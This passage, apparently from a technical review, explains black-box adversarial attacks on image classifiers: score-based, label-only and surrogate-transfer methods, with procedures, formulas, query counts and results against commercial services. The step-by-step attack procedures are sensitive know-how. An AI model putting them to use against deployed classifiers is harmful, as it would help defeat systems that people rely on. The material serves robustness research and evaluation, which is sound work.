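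The attacker chooses n, the number of noise patterns, so the number of queries per step no longer depends on the size of the image. But the estimate is poor when n is much smaller than d, the number of values in the image. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then typically about √(n/d), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. An image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so 100 noise patterns give a cosine of about 0.02. The attack still works because PGD takes many steps, over which the random parts of the estimates tend to cancel out while the small parts along the gradient add up.

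Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen target class for each and an L∞ budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness levels. With a limit of one million queries per image, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images and used a median of 11,550 queries. They estimated that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers needed millions. They also adapted NES to services that return only the top few scores or only labels, but these attacks took more queries.

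Bhagoji and colleagues compared their own method with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which they consider equivalent to this use of NES. On the same CIFAR-10 network, SPSA succeeded on 88.0% of images with 7,680 queries, while their method with groups of eight reached 99.0%. They found SPSA much more sensitive to its step sizes, so the choice of settings may explain some of the gap.

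### Using what the attacker already knows about gradients

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry asked whether any attacker could estimate the gradient more accurately than NES from the same queries. Measuring the slope bᵢ along a pattern uᵢ gives one linear equation, g · uᵢ = bᵢ, for the unknown gradient g. A few hundred such equations in thousands of unknowns have infinitely many solutions, and a standard choice is the shortest one, called the least-squares estimate. Ilyas and his colleagues proved that NES gives almost the same estimate when there are far fewer measurements than image values, and that least squares is in a precise sense the best choice for an attacker who knows nothing else about g.

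An attacker also knows that the gradients of image classifiers follow patterns. In an NES attack, the gradients at successive steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the previous estimate is a good starting point for the new one. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, as they tend to have similar colours, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole square tile of pixels.

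Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry combined both kinds of prior knowledge in an attack called Bandits. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns the payoffs of only the options they try. The attacker keeps a running estimate of the gradient and updates it with each new set of queries. The table shows results for untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception v3 with ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

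| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries when successful | Average queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, previous gradient only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On images where both NES and Bandits succeeded, reusing the previous gradient cut the number of queries by 30%. The average in the third column still rises slightly because it leaves out failed attacks. Bandits succeeded on many difficult images where NES had failed, and those images needed more queries. Query averages for attacks with different failure rates are comparable only on images where all of the attacks succeeded.

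Under an L2 bound, the complete version of Bandits also did better than NES, with a failure rate of 15.5% against 34.4%.

### Keeping random changes that help

In the attacks above, the attacker spends queries on measuring the gradient and then changes the image. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, combined the two in an attack called SimBA. The attacker first fixes a set of directions that are all perpendicular to each other and have length one. They then repeat a short procedure:

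1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Add s · q to the image, where s is a fixed step size, and query the target. If the confidence in the true class has fallen, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, subtract s · q instead and query again. Keep this change if it lowers the confidence.
4. If neither change helps, drop the direction.

The first attempt in a direction often works, so each direction takes only about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squares of the step lengths add up. After T accepted steps of size s, the perturbation has an L2 length of exactly s√T, before any clipping of pixel values. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 625 accepted steps give a length of 5.

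The simplest directions are the image's individual colour values. Guo and colleagues also used low-frequency cosine waves, which change the image in broad, smooth bands. When they tested random directions on a sample image with the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the direction lowered the confidence in the true class for 98% of the waves and 73% of the individual colour values.

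In tests against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of the images when it changed individual colour values, with an average of 1,665 queries and a perturbation L2 length of 3.98. When it added cosine waves instead, it succeeded on 97.8% with a length of 3.06. The paper gives the average number of queries for the waves as 1,283 in its results table and 1,232 in its text. These runs limited the number of steps but not the length of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a smaller problem, targeted attacks always succeeded, with an average of 322 queries and a length of 2.04.

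Guo and colleagues also tried SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns only its top labels with their scores. They tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images and succeeded for about 70% of them within 5,000 queries per image. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this cost at most $7.50 per image.

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes a test of SimBA that used the principal components of classifiers' gradients as directions. They worked far better than individual colour values but about as well as a well-chosen range of cosine waves, so SimBA probably can't get much more efficient with any single set of directions used for every image.

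### The Square Attack

In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out two weaknesses of SimBA. It makes only small changes to the image, and it can't undo a bad change because every later one is perpendicular to it. The Square Attack uses nearly the whole perturbation budget from the start and can overwrite earlier changes.

The attacker's loss is the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the procedure is:

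1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random. Clip the result to valid pixel values, query the target and record the margin.
2. Take the side length of the next square from a fixed schedule.
3. Place the square at a random position. Inside it, replace the current perturbation with +ε or −ε, choosing one random sign for each colour channel, and clip again.
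4. Query the target with this candidate image and compute its margin.
5. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the candidate. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
6. Stop if the target misclassifies the image or the queries run out. If not, return to step 2.

The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. On a 224 × 224 image with 10,000 queries available, they go from 50 pixels wide to three. Large squares make quick progress early, and small ones make finer adjustments later.

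Square changes suit convolutional networks, whose filters each read a small square patch of the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains more complete patches than any other arrangement, so it can shift more filter outputs by the maximum amount. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401 queries on average. Changing the same number of pixels in a square took 153 with independent signs and 73 with one sign per colour channel.

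They then compared the attack with Bandits and the cosine-wave version of SimBA on three ImageNet classifiers trained without a defence. Each attack was untargeted and could make up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell shows the failure rate, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Norm and ε | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.05 | Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
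| L∞, 0.05 | Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |
| L2, 5 | Bandits | 9.8%, 1,486 | 6.8%, 939 | 10.2%, 511 |
| L2, 5 | SimBA | 35.5%, 651 | 12.7%, 582 | 7.9%, 452 |
| L2, 5 | Square Attack | 7.1%, 1,100 | 0.7%, 616 | 0.8%, 377 |

The L∞ attack on VGG-16 needed a median of one query, so the random stripes alone were enough to fool the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded. This low median reflects the network and the generous budget as much as the search.

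SimBA's failure rate on ResNet-50 was much higher than in the tests by Guo and colleagues because the perturbation was now limited to a length of 5. On Inception v3, SimBA failed on more than a third of the images, so its apparent advantage over the Square Attack in query count is misleading. On the images where all three L2 attacks succeeded, SimBA needed 647 queries on average, compared with 352 for the Square Attack.

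### Why the Square Attack does not need useful gradients

An attacker who estimates gradients needs tiny changes to the image to change the loss measurably and in the right direction. Every estimated slope is close to zero if the loss is almost flat around the image, and if the loss is jagged, the slopes are large but following them doesn't help the attack. In both cases, finite differences fail for the same reason as white-box PGD, which relies on the same local slopes.

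The Square Attack only checks whether one image has a lower margin than another, without using the local slope. The two images are far apart. Inside the square, each colour value either stays the same or changes by up to 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. Such a change can move the image past a flat or jagged region to one where the target's scores really differ.

An attack that only compares scores can still depend on the slope near the current image, as SimBA does because its steps are small. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attacks on a network for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained this network to resist L∞ perturbations, and PGD with an L2 bound was known to work poorly on it because of gradient masking. The table shows the network's robust accuracy under L2 attacks.

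| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start (white-box) | 79.6% | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 random starts (white-box) | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% |

With 10,000 queries and a single run, the Square Attack found far more adversarial examples than PGD did with full access to the weights and 100 starts. A black-box attack therefore isn't always a weaker test than a white-box attack.

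The attack needs scores that differ between candidates. If a service rounds its scores so heavily that nearly every candidate returns the same numbers, the attacker has little to compare and is in a similar position to one who sees only the label.

### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Most of the high success rates above come from attacks on networks with no defence. Adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples, can lower these rates considerably, though the result depends on which examples are used.

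Bhagoji and colleagues attacked several versions of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most eight brightness levels. Ten steps with estimated gradients made a version trained on FGSM examples misclassify every image. A version trained on examples from an iterative attack misclassified 54.6% of images under ten steps with 61,440 queries, and 42.4% when the attack estimated gradients for groups of eight input values, using about 8,000 queries. The white-box version of the attack reached 57.3%, so hiding the gradients reduced the attack's success by less than three percentage points when the attacker could make enough queries. All three misclassification rates include errors the network made without an attack, on about 21% of ordinary test images, so the attacks added less than the percentages suggest.

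Andriushchenko and colleagues found an even smaller gap on MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The best white-box attacks known at the time had reduced the robust accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues to 88.13%, and the Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%. On a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, lower than the white-box record of 93.33%. These runs used up to a million queries per image, with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. That is practical for a researcher who owns the model and can query it freely, but not for an attacker who pays for each query or has to avoid detection.

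By 2023, Suya and colleagues considered random search the state of the art for attacks with a fixed perturbation budget and access to all the scores. They found gradient estimation better for minimising the perturbation's size. The attacks from 2018 and 2019 are still standard references. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls SimBA a strong baseline. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, divides them into gradient estimation and random search, and cites NES, Bandits, SimBA and the Square Attack as examples. Two other defence papers from 2026, *Dashed Line Defense* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also cite the Square Attack.

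Citations don't measure how well the newest attacks work, and the query counts here date from 2017 to 2019. For the networks and budgets in those experiments, these counts are upper limits on the number of queries an attacker needs today, because a newer attack can only reduce that number.

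## How can an attack work from the predicted label alone?

A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, uses only the target model's predicted label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes this as the most relevant case for real applications because deployed systems rarely output their confidence scores.

The finite differences used in score-based attacks fail when the attacker sees only the label, because a tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the label, so the estimated slope is zero. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) describe the attacker's loss as a step function that changes only where the label changes.

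Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, the surface where the target's prediction switches from one class to another. Two images on opposite sides of it receive different labels even if they are almost identical. Chen and Gu (2020) point out in *RayS* that an attacker who sees only labels has to look for information there.

The attacker starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be random noise, or the original blended with just enough noise to change the label. For a targeted attack, it can be any image that the target assigns to the chosen class. The starting perturbation is far too large, and the attack succeeds once the distance to the original falls within the perturbation budget. A query count therefore means little unless the distance reached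 is also reported.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel and his colleagues called their method the Boundary Attack. It is a random walk in which the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Draw random noise and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original image.
2. Add the noise to the current image, then correct the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. This is a sideways move.
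3. Move a little way towards the original.
4. Query the target. If it still misclassifies the image, continue from there. Otherwise, go back to the previous image and draw new noise.

The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack, using an extra query after the sideways move. If the boundary is almost flat at the scale of that move, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image misclassified. A much lower share means the moves are too large. The steps towards the original shrink as the image approaches it, and the attack ends when they are close to zero.

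The final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, the median of the mean squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The median was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for C&W, the white-box attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, a white-box attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one.

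This took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, whereas DeepFool needed seven predictions and 37 gradients. An attacker can stop much earlier if the perturbation only has to be hard to see. In one targeted attack, Brendel and colleagues started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it to resemble one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

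Brendel and his colleagues also tested networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that masks gradients by making the logits very large. FGSM failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked because it uses only the label. They describe the perturbations as fairly similar in size to those for ordinary networks. That fits their MNIST result, but on CIFAR-10 the mean squared change rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the perturbation was about 50% longer.

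Commercial models were harder to attack. Brendel and his colleagues fooled two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top label from each. But most of the mean squared changes to the images were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and some images had slightly visible noise.

### HopSkipJump

When the target rejects a step in the Boundary Attack, the attacker throws that answer away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use such answers to work out which way the boundary faces. Their attack, HopSkipJump, repeats the following steps:

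1. Use binary search to find the boundary between the original image x and a misclassified image. Query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Stop very close to the boundary, at an image x′ that the target still misclassifies.
2. Query n probes around x′ and use their labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The estimate should point into the misclassified region.
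3. Move from x′ along this direction. In round t, first try a step as long as the distance between x and x′ divided by √t. Halve the step until the target misclassifies the new image.
4. Start the next round from the new image.

Let φ be +1 for an image that the target misclassifies and −1 for any other image. In a targeted attack, φ is +1 only if the target predicts the chosen class. The estimated normal is

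v = (1/n) · Σ φ(x′ + r·uᵢ) · uᵢ

where each uᵢ is a random direction of length one and r is the length of the probes. If a probe lands in the misclassified region, the attacker adds its direction to the sum. If it lands on the other side, the attacker adds the opposite direction. Every term therefore points at least slightly into the misclassified region, while the parts that run along the boundary tend to cancel out. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, at the boundary, the average direction of v approaches the true normal as r shrinks to zero.

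The binary search always leaves x′ slightly inside the misclassified region, so more probes return +1 than −1, and if r is too small, all of them do. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright therefore set r to the image's current distance from the original divided by d, the number of values in the image, and place x′ much closer to the boundary than that. They also subtract the average of φ from each result before adding up the terms, which makes the estimate less noisy when one result is more common than the other.

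Most of the queries are probes. The first round uses 100, and the number grows with √t. Under an L2 norm, the binary search takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a 224 × 224 colour image. In the L∞ version, the attacker steps along the signs of v and moves back towards the original image by clipping each pixel value.

### A worked example with a straight boundary

Suppose an image has only two values, x₁ and x₂, and the target misclassifies it whenever 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is greater than 0.4. The original image is (0, 0). The closest point on the boundary is (0.24, 0.32), at a distance of 0.4, and the normal is (0.6, 0.8). The attacker knows none of this but has found that the target misclassifies (1, 0).

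The binary search runs along the line between these two images. The boundary crosses it at x₁ = 0.667.

| Query | Image | Label | The boundary is between | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | correct | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0) | wrong | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.625, 0) | correct | 0.625 and 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 4 | (0.6875, 0) | wrong | 0.625 and 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
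| 5 | (0.65625, 0) | correct | 0.65625 and 0.6875 | 0.03125 |

Each query halves the largest possible error, and after ten queries it is below 0.001. The attacker now has an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.667 and queries the model at four points near it.

| Probe direction u | Label | φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | wrong | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | wrong | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | correct | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
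| (−0.6, 0.8) | wrong | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The average of the last column is (0.3, 0.6). Scaled to length one, it becomes (0.447, 0.894), which is about 10 degrees from the true normal.

In the first round, the step is as long as the current distance, 0.667. It moves the image to (0.965, 0.596), which is further from the original but still misclassified. A second binary search, from this image back towards (0, 0), finds the boundary at about (0.366, 0.226). The distance is now 0.430, close to the minimum of 0.4. The step helped because the line back to the original now meets the boundary at nearly a right angle.

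The estimate is much worse for a real image. With far fewer probes than image values, the cosine of the angle between v and the true normal is typically about √(2n/πd). For 100 probes around a 224 × 224 colour image, this is about 0.02, compared with 0.98 in the example. Exact slopes along the same 100 directions, which NES estimates from the scores, would raise the cosine only to about 0.026. Using only the sign of each slope therefore lowers the cosine by about a fifth, so a decision-based attack probably needs most of its extra queries to find the boundary and stay close to it.

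### How many queries HopSkipJump needs

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on residual networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the median L2 length of the perturbation after a given number of queries.

| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
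| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

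On CIFAR-10, a length of 0.56 corresponds to a typical change of less than three brightness levels per value. The targeted version of HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the average length of 0.33 that targeted C&W reached with full access to the model. On ImageNet, targeted HopSkipJump was still far from C&W's average of 0.96 after 20,000 queries and did not match it within the limit of 25,000.

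HopSkipJump also reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network to 87.58%, using 50,000 queries and an L∞ budget of 0.3. The Square Attack, which had access to all the scores, reduced it to about the same level.

Services can slow such attacks by limiting the rate of requests. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would take 11 minutes, while the 1.2 million queries of a full Boundary Attack would take 11 hours. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, a pattern that services can look for. As another defence, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs to widen the boundary.

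### Searching for the direction with the nearest boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues turned the problem into one that the attacker can solve with finite differences after all. In their Opt-attack, the attacker looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest. For a direction a, the objective is

g(a) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the target misclassifies x + λ · a/‖a‖

In the two-dimensional example, the distance g is 0.667 for the direction (1, 0), 0.5 for (0, 1) and 0.4 for (0.6, 0.8). A small change in direction usually changes g only slightly, even though the label changes abruptly. The attacker can measure g by binary search, compare its values for nearby directions and turn towards the one with the smaller value.

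Each measurement takes tens of queries, and Cheng, Le and colleagues average over 20 random directions for each gradient estimate, so one estimate takes hundreds of queries. In their tests on CIFAR-10, Opt-attack found perturbations with an average L2 length of 0.145 using about 134,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed about 220,000 to reach 0.150. Opt-attack doesn't need the classifier to have gradients, so they also used it on gradient-boosted decision trees, where it found very small perturbations within 30,000 queries.

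*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced most of these searches with single queries. The attacker turns the direction slightly and queries an image at the old distance, g(a). If the target misclassifies it, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise, it is further away. The attacker doesn't learn how much the distance changed but can combine 200 such answers to estimate the gradient, much as in HopSkipJump.

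Sign-OPT's perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 length of 0.26 after 4,000 queries, compared with 0.77 for Opt-attack and 3.12 for the Boundary Attack. On ResNet-50, the average was 1.21 after 160,000 queries, smaller than the 1.51 of the white-box C&W attack. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found that HopSkipJump used a similar number of queries to Sign-OPT. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation.

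### RayS and SignFlip

These attacks were mainly designed for the L2 norm. Under an L∞ budget, the best attack on a straight boundary moves every value by the same amount, up or down, as in FGSM. Chen and Gu's attack, RayS, therefore searches only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, without estimating gradients.

The attacker starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image, and measures the distance to the boundary. They then reverse the signs in one block of the image at a time, large blocks first. After each reversal, they query the image at the shortest distance found so far along the new direction. If the target classifies it correctly, the new direction is no better and the attacker drops it after that single query. If the target misclassifies it, a binary search finds the shorter distance.

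With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, RayS succeeded against ResNet-50 on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet images, using an average of 574 queries. Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0% and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, RayS and HopSkipJump both succeeded more than 99% of the time, but RayS used an average of 793 queries and HopSkipJump 1,022.

SignFlip uses a similar idea. According to Djilani and colleagues, the attacker shrinks the perturbation by projection, reverses the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, and checks whether the image is still adversarial. They expect SignFlip to work less well under an L2 norm.

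The results for older attacks vary greatly between papers. In the HopSkipJump paper, the median L∞ perturbation for untargeted attacks on ImageNet was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so the attack must have succeeded within a budget of 0.05 on at least half of the images. In Chen and Gu's tests, it succeeded within that budget on only a fifth of the images after 10,000 queries.

Results for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet show a similar discrepancy. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report a median L2 perturbation of 2.71 after 20,000 queries, while Cheng, Singh and colleagues report perturbations of 3.0 or less for only 16.6% of images after 30,000 queries. All four tests used 50-layer residual networks, though with different images and possibly different implementations or settings. In both cases, the older attack did worse in the paper that introduced a competing attack. A comparison with an older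 attack is therefore most convincing when the researchers first reproduce its published results.

### When the label-only attack is stronger

RayS sometimes found adversarial examples that attacks with much more access had missed. Chen and Gu tested five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. The table shows each network's robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

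| Training method | PGD, 100 steps (white-box) | Square Attack (scores) | RayS (label only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the first two networks, RayS is slightly less effective than the attacks that use more information from the model, as is usual. The other three networks look more robust than the first two under PGD but are less robust under RayS.

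Chen and Gu think the loss functions are partly to blame. A model can have the same confidence in the true class for two images, and therefore the same cross-entropy loss, even if it has nearly as much confidence in a wrong class for only one of them. PGD treats both as equally promising. Distance to the boundary is a more direct measure, since the misclassified image closer to the original is always better for the attacker.

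### Label-only attacks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still refining the search for a good direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual method as starting from a point on the boundary, then improving the direction and shrinking the perturbation. Its own method is designed to estimate the signs of the gradient with fewer queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a method meant to speed up the kind of search that Opt-attack introduced. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a search in the compressed representation of an image-generating network instead of among the pixels.

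Another approach is to give the attacker more than the predicted label. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), the attacker also uses surrogate models. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses no surrogates but gives a targeted attacker one or more images that the target already assigns to the chosen class. It treats attacks with one such image and attacks with several as separate settings, which is useful because several starting images give the attacker more directions to try, even though the target still returns only labels.

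### The top-k experiment

Suya and colleagues found that published attacks using the label and its confidence score did worse than attacks using only the label, although the extra information should let them do at least as well. They ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries per image against a model that returned only its top label and that label's confidence.

In this setting, a targeted attacker can see the confidence of the chosen class only while the target ranks that class first. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to these conditions and compared it with the existing attack for top-k scores, Ilyas and colleagues' version of NES. The adapted Square Attack did much better as the number of queries grew. However, SignFlip, which keeps the chosen class in first place and ignores the confidence, beat the adapted Square Attack at most query counts.

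The score can't have made the attacker's task harder, because anyone who receives it can ignore it and run SignFlip. The result reflects how much work researchers have put into each setting. They have developed many attacks for labels alone and many for complete scores, but hardly any for top-k scores. Suya and colleagues suspect that an attack using the extra score could do considerably better than SignFlip, but their first attempts to combine the two didn't achieve this.

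A fair test at any level of access should therefore include the best attacks that need less access. Testing the top-k setting with only the two attacks designed for it would have overestimated the model's robustness. Testing Chen and Gu's networks with only PGD would have done the same. The network trained with feature scattering had 70.4% accuracy under PGD, but a white-box attacker can also run RayS, so its white-box robust accuracy is at most 44.5%.

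## When is an attack through a surrogate model black-box?

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack such as PGD on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and submits the resulting image to the target. The attack transfers if the target misclassifies the image too. Researchers usually call such attacks black-box because the gradients come from a different network, but surrogates differ greatly in how the attacker obtained them and in how much they have in common with the target.

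### Why adversarial examples transfer

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that adversarial examples for one model often fool another with a different architecture or training set, as long as both perform the same task.

A comparison of the two models' input gradients shows how this can happen. Let a be the surrogate's gradient for an image and b the target's. If the attacker moves the image a short distance ε along a, the target's loss rises by about

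ε · ‖b‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between a and b. A white-box attacker would move along b and gain ε‖b‖, so cos θ is the share of that gain that the attacker keeps when using the surrogate. Two random directions in the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image typically have a cosine of about 0.002. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 is far better than that, and also better than the 0.02 that an NES attacker gets from 200 queries.

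The NES attacker's one advantage is that their errors are random and tend to cancel out over many steps, while a surrogate tends to be wrong in the same way at every step. Taking more steps against the surrogate can therefore raise its loss without raising the target's.

Researchers are less sure why separately trained networks have similar gradients. Djilani and colleagues list at least ten theories of transfer. One is that models trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries. Another is that they learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the class, so an attack that disturbs these patterns fools several models. A third theory links adversarial transfer to knowledge transfer, so adversarial examples should transfer well between two models if what one has learned is useful to the other, as in fine-tuning. That would matter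 for pruned networks, which inherit most of what they know from the original network. But Djilani and colleagues consider much of the evidence for these theories incomplete, because the experiments used simple attacks, large budgets or weak defences.

### How attackers improve transfer

An attacker who optimises an image for a single surrogate may end up exploiting its quirks. Most improvements aim to prevent this, and Suya and colleagues group them by the part of the attack they change.

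Some stabilise the gradient. With momentum, the attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sum:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖

The constant μ sets how much of the earlier sum carries over. Directions that recur at every step build up, and those that appear only once fade. In the translation-invariant attack, the attacker also blurs the gradient, which is roughly equivalent to averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image.

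In input augmentation, the attacker resizes or shifts the image, or mixes in part of another, before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation has to work under many conditions. Other attackers change the loss to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features instead of its final scores, since different networks may share those features more widely. An attacker can also look for a perturbation that fools every model in an ensemble of surrogates, or train a network to generate adversarial examples directly.

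Transfer without queries is unreliable even with such improvements. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack combining momentum with translation invariance on five undefended networks, using the ImageNet classifier ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The L2 budget allowed a typical change of about eight brightness levels per value. The attack succeeded on 68.6% of images against ResNet-50, which is from the surrogate's own family, and on 44.3% to 51.3% against the four networks from other families.

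### Papernot's substitute training

The attacks above assume that the attacker already has a good surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to make one by querying the target. Their attacker sees only predicted labels and doesn't know the target's architecture or training data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
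2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Query the target with every image in the set and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on these labels.
5. Make a new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set and return to step 3.

In the fifth step, called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, the attacker computes

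x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

where c is the label that the target gave to x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that class, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of all the surrogate's outputs with respect to all its inputs, and the attacker uses the row for class c. Suppose an image has just two values, (0.4, 0.6), and the surrogate's output for class c rises with the first value and falls with the second. The new image is then (0.5, 0.5). The attacker asks the target to label it, and so learns how the target behaves in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly.

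Papernot and colleagues also queried the target with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from the target's outputs. The researchers suspect that the noise was too unlike real images.

The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. After a few rounds, the attacker can save queries by extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen images each round. With 400 images per round after the third, ten rounds take 3,600 queries. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds also helps, possibly because repeated steps in one direction push the values out of the valid range.

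### What the substitute attack achieved

Papernot and colleagues first attacked a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them automatically on MNIST and hosted online. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, they trained a surrogate that reached 81.20% accuracy, compared with the target's 94.97%. They ran FGSM on the surrogate with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. They trained a second surrogate starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. The attack therefore didn't need images from the target's own data set.

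These rates include the roughly 5% of images that the target would have misclassified anyway. The budget was also very large, at about 77 brightness levels.

Once the attacker has trained a surrogate, they can use it to attack any number of images without further queries. The trackpad surrogate needed about 6,400 queries, and the researchers used it to attack 10,000 images, which is less than one query per image. The Square Attack and HopSkipJump need new queries for each image.

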